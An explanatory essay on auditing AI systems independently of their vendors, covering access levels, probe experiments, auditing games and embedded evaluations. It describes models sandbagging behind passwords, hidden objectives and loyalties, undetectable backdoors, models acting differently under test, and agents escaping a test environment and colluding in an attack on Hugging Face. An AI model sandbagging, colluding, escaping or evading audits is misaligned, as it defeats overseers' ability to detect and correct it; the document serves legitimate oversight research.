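# Independent oversight of AI systems without relying on the vendor

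## What independence from the vendor means

Independent oversight of an AI system means that someone other than the company that makes or sells it examines how it behaves and reports the result. The usual form is an audit, in which a qualified outsider gathers evidence and compares it with a law, a contract, a technical standard or the company's own claims. A food inspector can buy a product in a shop and take it to a laboratory, but most commercial AI systems run on machines that the company controls. Outsiders can type something in and read the response, but they have to ask the company for nearly everything else.

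Taking part in an audit is also different from controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and report their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. Kenya's AI Safety Institute did not fully meet this standard in a 2025 international exercise. Its researchers built test tasks on fraud and phishing, translated material into Kiswahili and co-authored the report, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no published record shows Kenya running a model. In the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues coded, evaluators who designed the tests without controlling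 the infrastructure never got beyond partial independence. Twelve is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because whoever owns the machines can switch them off.

Suppose a city buys a system that reads housing benefit applications and flags some of them for a fraud check before the city pays. Applicants complain that it flags the wrong people, and the city council wants the system checked.

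### The system and its parts

The city bought more than a model, so checking the model, including its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves), would cover only part of the purchase. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters plus the architecture that uses them. A system is one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects them. Under these definitions, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before each user's input) is outside the model, as is a database that the system searches for documents while answering. An adapter, a small trained add-on that adjusts the weights, is part of the model. Filters that screen inputs or outputs may be inside or outside the model, depending on whether they contain trained parameters.

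The weights in the city's system might come from a general-purpose language model that another company trained. The vendor would then have added a prompt with the benefit rules, a database of local regulations, a tool that queries the tax register, and a cut-off score above which an application gets a flag. Lowering the cut-off would lead to more families being investigated, even though the weights hadn't changed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem configuration drift. A new tool, a looser filter or a change in how the system routes requests among several models can make an earlier audit misleading even though the model has stayed the same.

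A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so engineers can use it to check that a file has stayed the same. Two parties can also compare hashes to confirm that they hold identical copies without showing each other the contents. A matching hash for the city's weights file would still leave the prompt, the cut-off and the tax-register tool unchecked.

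The distinction between model and system also affects who is held responsible for a failure. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese prosecution in which the court convicted the AlienChat application's developers of producing obscene material. The court located the fault in the components they had built around the model, which an audit of the model alone would not have examined.

### The parties

The developer trains the model. The vendor, often the same company, sells or serves the system. The deployer, here the city, uses the system on people or tasks. The auditor examines the system. The regulator is a public authority with legal powers over some or all of the others.

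The EU's AI Act divides the roles a little differently. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's text, defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. That covers developers and many vendors. A "downstream provider" builds a system around a model, its own or someone else's. "Deployer" has nearly its everyday meaning but excludes personal, non-professional use. "Conformity assessment bodies" do outside testing and certification, and national "market surveillance authorities" enforce the rules.

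The roles matter to the city because the vendor may itself be a customer of the underlying model's developer. Even an honest vendor may be unable to tell an auditor what data went into that model, because it bought access on the developer's terms. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a company building on someone else's advanced model is fully credible only if that model has also been audited.

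### How much the auditor sees

Auditors describe their access with terms borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the standard definitions and adds a category, outside-the-box access, for material around the model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | In the city's case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs, nothing more | Submits invented applications and notes which ones draw a flag |
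| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal information such as output probabilities | Also sees how close each application came to a flag |
| White-box | Weights, architecture and activations (the intermediate values a model computes on its way to an answer) | Traces what inside the model drives the score |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, internal test results | Reads the past cases the model learned from and the vendor's own error tests |

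Researchers define access labels such as "white-box" differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training on new examples) as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box. The glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* includes training data in white-box access, but in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box access typically excludes it. A contract that promises the city "white-box access" therefore guarantees very little unless the included items are written down.

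It is also somewhat unclear who gets what level of access in practice. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) assigns grey-box access to trusted third-party auditors, grey- or white-box access to regulators, and black-box access to outside researchers and users. But Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed assessments of the most advanced models up to December 2025, found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and that even privileged ones usually worked black-box. Experiments in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) showed that more access helps with some tasks more than others.

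### Five points of control

A vendor can influence an audit by controlling any of five things: whether auditors get access, which model they are shown, which records they receive, what is published, and how the auditors are selected and paid.

Evaluators need access to a system before they can test it. The city's vendor can refuse an audit outright, as some public contracts have allowed, or it can agree and offer four days and a few hundred queries. Commenters told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that lack of access to a system's components was among the chief barriers to accountability (*Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation*, 2024). Evaluators also need enough time with the system. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two experienced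 evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Even if an auditor gains access, the vendor sets up the test copy, and the auditor has to trust that it matches the system now scoring applications. The two can differ without any intent to deceive. Brundage and colleagues report that model providers under heavy load have swapped in weaker or compressed versions without notice, and that updates during an evaluation have invalidated earlier results. Deliberate substitution has precedents in other industries. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner on the test bench than on the road.

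The auditor will also want last year's decision logs, the vendor's internal tests, complaints, and a list of changes since launch. A missing record is harder to notice than a forged one, because the auditor has nothing to compare it with. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and treat it as the core difficulty of the most demanding audits. The city is better placed than most to deal with it, because it holds the applications and knows how the fraud checks turned out, so the auditor can get part of the record without going through the vendor.

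Someone also has to publish the findings. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that regulators and the public rarely see the terms on scope, access and publication rights. A right to redact is defensible when a report describes a security vulnerability, but it is open to abuse when the vendor alone decides what counts as sensitive. In one example of a partial remedy, METR, a non-profit evaluator, read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

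A vendor can influence evaluators less visibly by choosing and paying them. An audit firm hired this way knows that the vendor will also choose next year's auditor. Unpaid evaluators feel similar pressure to please the vendor, since their access to the next model depends on staying on good terms.

A single review can face several of these problems at once. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Placing evaluators inside the developer does not by itself solve these problems. *Embedded Assessments for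 Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes such an arrangement, warns that too much company control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence.

Taking some of the five points out of the vendor's hands can leave others under its control. The city could choose and pay its own auditor, guarantee publication, and still receive a test copy with a different cut-off. Testing from outside needs little cooperation from the vendor but examines only outputs, whereas deep inspection takes money and months and risks a leak. Brundage and colleagues grade audits partly by how much the auditor must accept on the company's word. In January 2026 they judged the upper two of their four grades, where auditors try to rule out deliberate deception, to be infeasible, both technically and organisationally.

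### The dispute over access

Outsiders can distrust a vendor's evidence without thinking the vendor dishonest. A company that tests its own product also decides whether to release it, while racing competitors, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. They draw a comparison with aviation, where the US regulator had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself. Two crashes killed 346 people, and in internal surveys 39% of the Boeing employees meant to represent the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management. This is good evidence of how self-certification fails under commercial pressure, but it doesn't show how often AI vendors make their results look better than they are. A vendor's evidence still has value, because its staff usually see far more of the system than outsiders do. But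 readers of the published version often cannot tell under what conditions a test ran, or whether someone softened a bad result.

Vendors have reasons to restrict access to a model's weights, the most serious being the risk of theft. Anyone who copies the weights gets the core of the product without paying to train it, and can run it without the vendor's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

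Giving an auditor access can also expose trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Even narrow access can be enough to expose one. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which even ordinary query access was enough to extract training data or to train an imitation of the model. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, stronger access generally brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. An auditor who serves several competing companies may also unintentionally carry know-how between them.

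The city should take the privacy objection most seriously. Logs and training data can contain people's incomes, illnesses and family circumstances, and in a benefits system they almost certainly do. Another objection is that supervised access takes staff time.

The weight these reasons deserve is contested. Charnock and colleagues think leaks by evaluators are unlikely and the risks probably manageable. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be the greater danger, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. Both papers argue by analogy with other industries, where auditors handle secrets under confidentiality agreements or on the owner's premises; the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities on this basis. Neither paper cites a measured leak rate. Casper and colleagues also concede that designing a secure interface for deep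 inspection is an unsolved problem. Sharing a small sample of weights may be harmless, but certain calculations involving the weights could let an auditor reconstruct them.

Even if we accept the vendors' reasons in full, they do not cover all five points. Fear of theft is a good argument for keeping the weights on the vendor's servers and screening the people who come near them, and it can justify cutting a technical detail from a published report. It has no bearing on who should choose or pay the auditor. The usual safeguard against theft also leaves the auditor dependent on the vendor. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that let an auditor run white-box tests on a model without being able to copy it. An auditor who works this way never holds the weights, and so must rely on the vendor's assurance that the model being tested is the right one.

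## What each level of access lets an auditor find

In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated and argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

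An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of what users might type, so the auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and rare failures tend to fall outside those guesses. A vendor who knows the tests can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. When a test does turn up a bad answer, the auditor can't tell whether the model or a filter around it was responsible.

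With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to find inputs that break the system instead of searching by trial and error. Gradients measure how much the output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. Fine-tuning the model can show whether an ability the developer tried to train away comes back. An auditor can also search the model's activations for particular concepts. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect answers in which the model did not pander to a user's politics. If no classifier could predict those politics from the model's internals, the auditor would have stronger evidence that they don't affect the answers.

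Some problems are easiest to find by examining training data instead of the model. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, from the same year, is more positive about black-box access, which it treats as the necessary minimum. The same black-box test works on systems with different architectures, and it covers the whole system. Testing the whole system matters to the city because its cut-off score and prompt sit outside the model.

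Few people had measured what each level of access lets an auditor find. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) said that evidence on the risks and benefits of different kinds of access was generally lacking. A year later, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) still argued partly by analogy, comparing black-box evaluation to biology without a microscope.

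### Trading access against queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues reported some measurements in November 2026. They train a probe, a small neural network that acts as the auditor, on examples with known answers, then score it on new ones. They vary how much of the target model's interior the probe receives, how many queries the auditor can make, and the probe's parameter count, a proxy for computing power.

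A neural network computes its output through a series of layers, and those between the input and output are called hidden layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the target's output. The next level adds the raw score or the word probabilities behind that output. Further levels add the activations of hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues draw lines through the combinations of access level and number of queries that perform equally well, like contour lines on a map. An auditor can use these lines to see how many extra queries, if any, would make up for a missing layer.

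| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a manipulated response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per classifier | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a lie | 4 language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

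The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average prediction for one group and its average for another. In the city's case, it could be the difference in flag rates between citizens and non-citizens. Access to internals barely helped, cutting the average error of the estimate by 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. One would expect this, because an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate the two averages. This result doesn't address Casper and colleagues' objection that a system can pass a simple statistical test of equal treatment and still reason in a biased way.

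In the manipulation task, a simulated developer receives one query and returns the classifier's response to a different one. To make the swap hard to spot, it picks the closest input that gets the opposite prediction with similar confidence. The city's vendor could do the same. If the auditor submitted an invented application that the system would flag, the vendor could return the result for a similar application that the system wouldn't flag.

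Goyal and colleagues score detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Probes that received only the yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. A "no flag" looks the same whichever application produced it. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added a further 0.05. The resulting average is only about 0.7, but it includes probes with very few queries or parameters. Beyond about 100 queries per classifier, more queries helped little.

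The vendor also supplies the activations, so an auditor who distrusts the vendor has reason to doubt them too. The simulated developer handed over genuine activations from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues think faking activations across many layers would be harder than flipping an output, but they did not test a developer who forges activations to match the query.

### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies by language models. A system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gets a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. The probe receives the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

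Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probes' AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. More transcripts only partly made up for the lack of a hidden layer. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

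Scores on Mistral's model, one of the four tested, kept improving with deeper layers, although more transcripts could make up for missing layers. If one layer of activations were enough for models in general, an auditor could ask for that instead of the weights, which a vendor might find easier to grant. With only the reply text, scores ranged from 0.78 on Mistral's model to 0.91 on Google's Gemma. A regulator who used Gemma to decide how much access auditors need would probably set the requirement too low for Mistral's model.

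The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie that were missing from their training. Goyal and colleagues tried three:

- denying knowledge of an answer after a user has stated a harmful purpose
- choosing a different answer under that pressure from the one the model gives in neutral conditions
- claiming the opposite of an established self-description

With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. For the changed answers, it was close to chance, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Training on more than about 560 transcripts tended to slightly worsen results on new lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to recognise the effects of a system prompt that asks for deception, which may be absent when a lie arises another way.

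An auditor rarely knows what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is probably the more relevant figure. The drop is also a problem for the sycophancy example. If a probe can't find a user's politics in the activations, the information may be absent, or the auditor may have trained the probe on the wrong examples.

Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose one reply in a hundred is a lie, and a detector catches 90% of lies but wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. Out of 10,000 replies, it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies.

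There are other reasons these numbers may not carry over to a real audit. The small classifiers had five input features and learned from synthetic data. The fairness and manipulation probes trained on more than a thousand similar classifiers with known answers, whereas the city's auditor has one vendor's system and doesn't know the answers. The contour plots show the best of 64 runs for each combination, which a real auditor couldn't count on. A better probe design, though, might learn more from the same resources. It is safer to conclude that the value of access depends on the auditor's question. Goyal and colleagues want audit rules to set access, queries and compute together for each purpose, which would add to tiered schemes like the one Charnock and colleagues propose.

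### Auditing games

Goyal and colleagues covered no level of access beyond activations, so their results don't show how much an auditor gains from access to weights, training data or fine-tuning. Auditing games give some evidence on these. In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a concealed flaw, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams audited a model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data uncovered it, while the team that could only query the model through an API (an interface for sending queries from a program) did not. This is limited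 evidence that deeper access helps, because only one team worked without it and we can't tell whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

Some evidence suggests that access to the training data can matter a great deal. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that a fixed set of black-box tests never exposed a narrow hidden loyalty unless the auditors knew whom the model favoured, while a check of the training data picked out the examples that had created it.

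Weights alone were not enough in a game about hidden capabilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that score below their true ability on a test, which could lead a developer or regulator to overlook a dangerous skill. The auditors received five models. The team that built them had trained two to underperform by copying the mistakes of a real, weaker model unless the input contained a particular password or format. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits meant to look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives.

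The auditors had the weights and 160 person-hours, but at first they were not allowed to train the models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and ran probes for deception. They judged one of the five models correctly and suspected all three harmless ones. The only model they were confident in deploying was one of the two sandbaggers. The probes had correctly flagged that model, but they also raised false alarms over the odd habits, so the auditors didn't rely on them.

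The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The auditors' final tally was two out of five. They ran out of time to try the method on every test, and Taylor and colleagues think trying it on all of them would probably have exposed the other sandbagger.

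With one auditing team and five models, the game can't provide a reliable detection rate. The other team had also deliberately trained the models to underperform, and accidental sandbagging may be easier or harder to find. Still, this is good evidence for Casper and colleagues' claim that auditors need to be able to fine-tune models. An auditor can do this without holding the weights, and Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI already offered fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 through an API.

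### When queries do better

Casper and colleagues also expected a lot from interpretability tools, which try to make sense of a model's internals, but the evidence for these is weaker. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. A second model then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. Interpretability tools helped, but black-box methods based on prefilling did best in all three settings. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue.

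Sheshadri and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for one country's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. Each used another model to write many varied prompts or openings for the target to continue. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of easier models, but made the agent slightly worse on the models with the strongest training against confession.

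The agent often failed to use good evidence. When it audited a model that hard-coded the answers to programming tests, a white-box tool showed it features about competitive programming problems, but it kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such tools. They also didn't test gradient-based attacks, so their results don't bear on that part of the 2024 argument.

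In these two studies, "black-box" access includes options that many chat products don't give users, such as writing the start of the model's reply or having it continue raw text. Cywiński and colleagues class some of these options as non-standard, and an auditor who needs them may have to ask the vendor for access.

The best result so far for queries alone comes from auditing simpler models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained models that use 25 clinical variables to predict death or dependency after a stroke. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as underestimating the risk for a subgroup of patients, and mixed these with eight clean models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times and could only ask for predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models,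 typically in about 15 minutes. For two neural networks, Liu and Yang also gave it the weights, but this barely improved its description of what the networks computed.

This should encourage the city if its fraud score depends on a modest number of fields. But a flaw that affects a whole subgroup is much easier to find than a rare trigger. GPT-6 Astra also received a precise score for every invented patient, and no vendor interfered or limited the number of queries. The city's auditor might see only "flag" or "no flag".

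The false alarms would also take work to sort out. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those reports failed a test set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not in the model. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for the three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws, so an auditor who knows what to look for may not need a language model.

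### What full access cannot rule out

Even with the weights, the training data and plenty of time, the city's auditor might miss a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with the right key change the system's output by altering the input very slightly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires a company to train its loan classifier. The company could then tell customers, for a fee, which minor digits in their application to change so that the bank approves the loan. In the city's case, someone could sell claimants a way to avoid fraud checks.

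Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier so that an auditor with only queries has no practical way of finding it. For certain training methods, they proved that having the weights and training data doesn't help either. Training usually starts from random numbers. The trainer replaces them with numbers that look random but contain the key, then follows the agreed procedure. To tell these numbers from random ones, an auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem, and the proof assumes, as cryptographers believe, that no practical program can solve it.

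These white-box results cover simple networks with a single hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a related result for a class of deep networks, under restrictions that include a fixed random first layer. These proofs show that white-box access can't guarantee in general that a model is free of backdoors. They don't cover the way companies train today's large language models, and they aren't evidence that any vendor has planted such a backdoor.

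The weights an auditor examines may also differ from those in use, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to deal with a backdoor without detecting it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the backdoor's changes to the input are. A trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that withstands it. Further training may not help either, since some of their backdoors survive it. A more direct remedy is to check the training. The customer supplies the random numbers, and the trainer proves that it followed the agreed procedure. This suits a customer who only rents computing power. It is much harder when the vendor also designs the training, and the city bought a system that was already trained.

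## Access granted by the developer

An auditor who wants to fine-tune a model or read its activations normally has to ask the developer. The usual alternative to handing over the weights is structured access, in which the developer keeps them on its own servers and lets approved people use the model in specified ways through an interface. Toby Shevlane set out the idea in 2022 as an alternative to publishing models for anyone to download. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager applied it to outside researchers and asked what access their work required.

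An auditor can, for example, fine-tune a model without access to its files. The auditor uploads training examples, the developer's servers train a copy of the model on them, and the auditor then queries the copy. Charnock and colleagues list further safeguards that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an evaluator opens, and reading rooms on company premises. Some AI companies may have no staff with experience running these safeguards.

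Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code doesn't specify what that means, except that access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access to match each phrase.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might suit |
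|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3, "more innovative" | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The information a developer shares might cover training data, its own test results, safeguards and how it has configured the model for users. Charnock and colleagues treat time separately; current practice ranges from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Longer evaluations can also benefit the developer, because an evaluator who has time to repeat a test may discover that an alarming result was a mistake.

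Their grey-box category includes limited access to activations, which many others would call white-box. Grey-box access could therefore include the single hidden layer that most helped Goyal and colleagues' probes detect lies.

These levels give companies and evaluators a common vocabulary, but they don't oblige anyone to offer a particular level. The developer is also the first to know whether an update is minor. If it wrongly describes a new model as a small revision, evaluators get only black-box access and minimal information, so they are poorly placed to correct that description.

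### Letting someone else choose the auditors

Structured access would work just as well if the developer ran the interface and someone else decided who could use it. A university consortium, a non-profit or a public authority could review applications, and the developer would have to admit whoever passed. The EU has a similar arrangement for social media. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers who want internal data from the largest platforms apply to a national regulator, which decides whether they qualify. The platform can ask for changes to a request on grounds such as security or trade secrets.

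This would stop the city's vendor from turning away an auditor with a reputation for harsh reports. The vendor would still set up the test copy and supply the records, so an independent gatekeeper would take over only the decisions about entry and selection. AI developers have mostly kept those decisions too, even in the much closer arrangements some began offering in 2026.

### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

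Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of a model that the company was about to release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing this copy could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Companies use new models internally, often long before release, and a misaligned model could do damage there, for example by trying to corrupt the training of its successor.

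Some of the risk also lies in the company's procedures, so someone has to examine the company as well as the model. An auditor with full white-box access to a model still wouldn't know whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs, or what staff do when an alarm goes off.

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this allows deeper and more flexible work, and can be more secure than sending the same material outside. An evaluator on site can follow up an odd result by asking for another log or another conversation, which is difficult when both sides fixed the test's format weeks earlier.

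METR tried an intermediate arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, then published a joint report after the companies approved which confidential details it could disclose. Because the exercise assessed companies rather than a particular model, METR can repeat it without waiting for a model release.

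### Six days at OpenAI

For its next large inquiry, METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in on terms it described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, arrived at OpenAI's offices on the evening of 29 July, 16 days after the end of the period they were to study.

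The original plan was for two days. In its first report, the team raised questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and OpenAI invited the three back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they pointed out gaps in the records, so OpenAI invited them again on 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. On that last visit they learned that a term that kept appearing in the agents' messages, which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent. METR published its report on 26 August.

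OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company's internal investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat were also out of scope. The team had seven questions to answer, including what the agents did and in what order, how they worked together, and why they joined an attack they recognised was outside their tasks.

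The three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. They couldn't read that much in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The investigators also knew that a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. Even so, they could report that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been communicating and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, which nobody could have learned by testing a released model.

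METR took no payment, but it accepted free API credits from OpenAI and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Credits are less of a temptation than a fee because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them. The size of the investigation still depended on OpenAI's willingness to provide the credits and to let the team send queries at an unusually high rate.

METR and OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms in general and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some figures. METR states at the top of the report that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

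OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR says in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies. It was aware that the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in after future incidents, and this affected how it drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR stands by its substantive claims and deserves credit for disclosing the pressure, but readers can't tell which passages would have been blunter without it.

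OpenAI wrote its own report on the incident, drawing partly on METR's work. METR didn't see the report before publication, and the agreed scope didn't include checking its claims. METR therefore hasn't vouched for OpenAI's account, although someone who knew only that METR had conducted an independent inquiry might assume it had.

### The pledges of September 2026

A few weeks later, company leaders promised much more access. They called for pacing the development of the most advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The companies committed to giving outsiders "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment. Anthropic pledged first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

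Later that month OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for how they should work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle was to give the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers commonly accept a similar delay when they find a vulnerability. The delay is harder to justify when the company can't fix the problem quickly, or when the finding bears on whether it should release a model.

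Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
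| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints and training data; test results; monitoring records; some of the researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, which it monitors and debugs by studying the models' internals | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
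| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected internal tests; past transcripts; safety documentation |

The work varies widely in length and purpose. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six for four months. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, and the two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well make the models safer, but an assessment written mainly for the company is of limited use to anyone trying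 to oversee that company.

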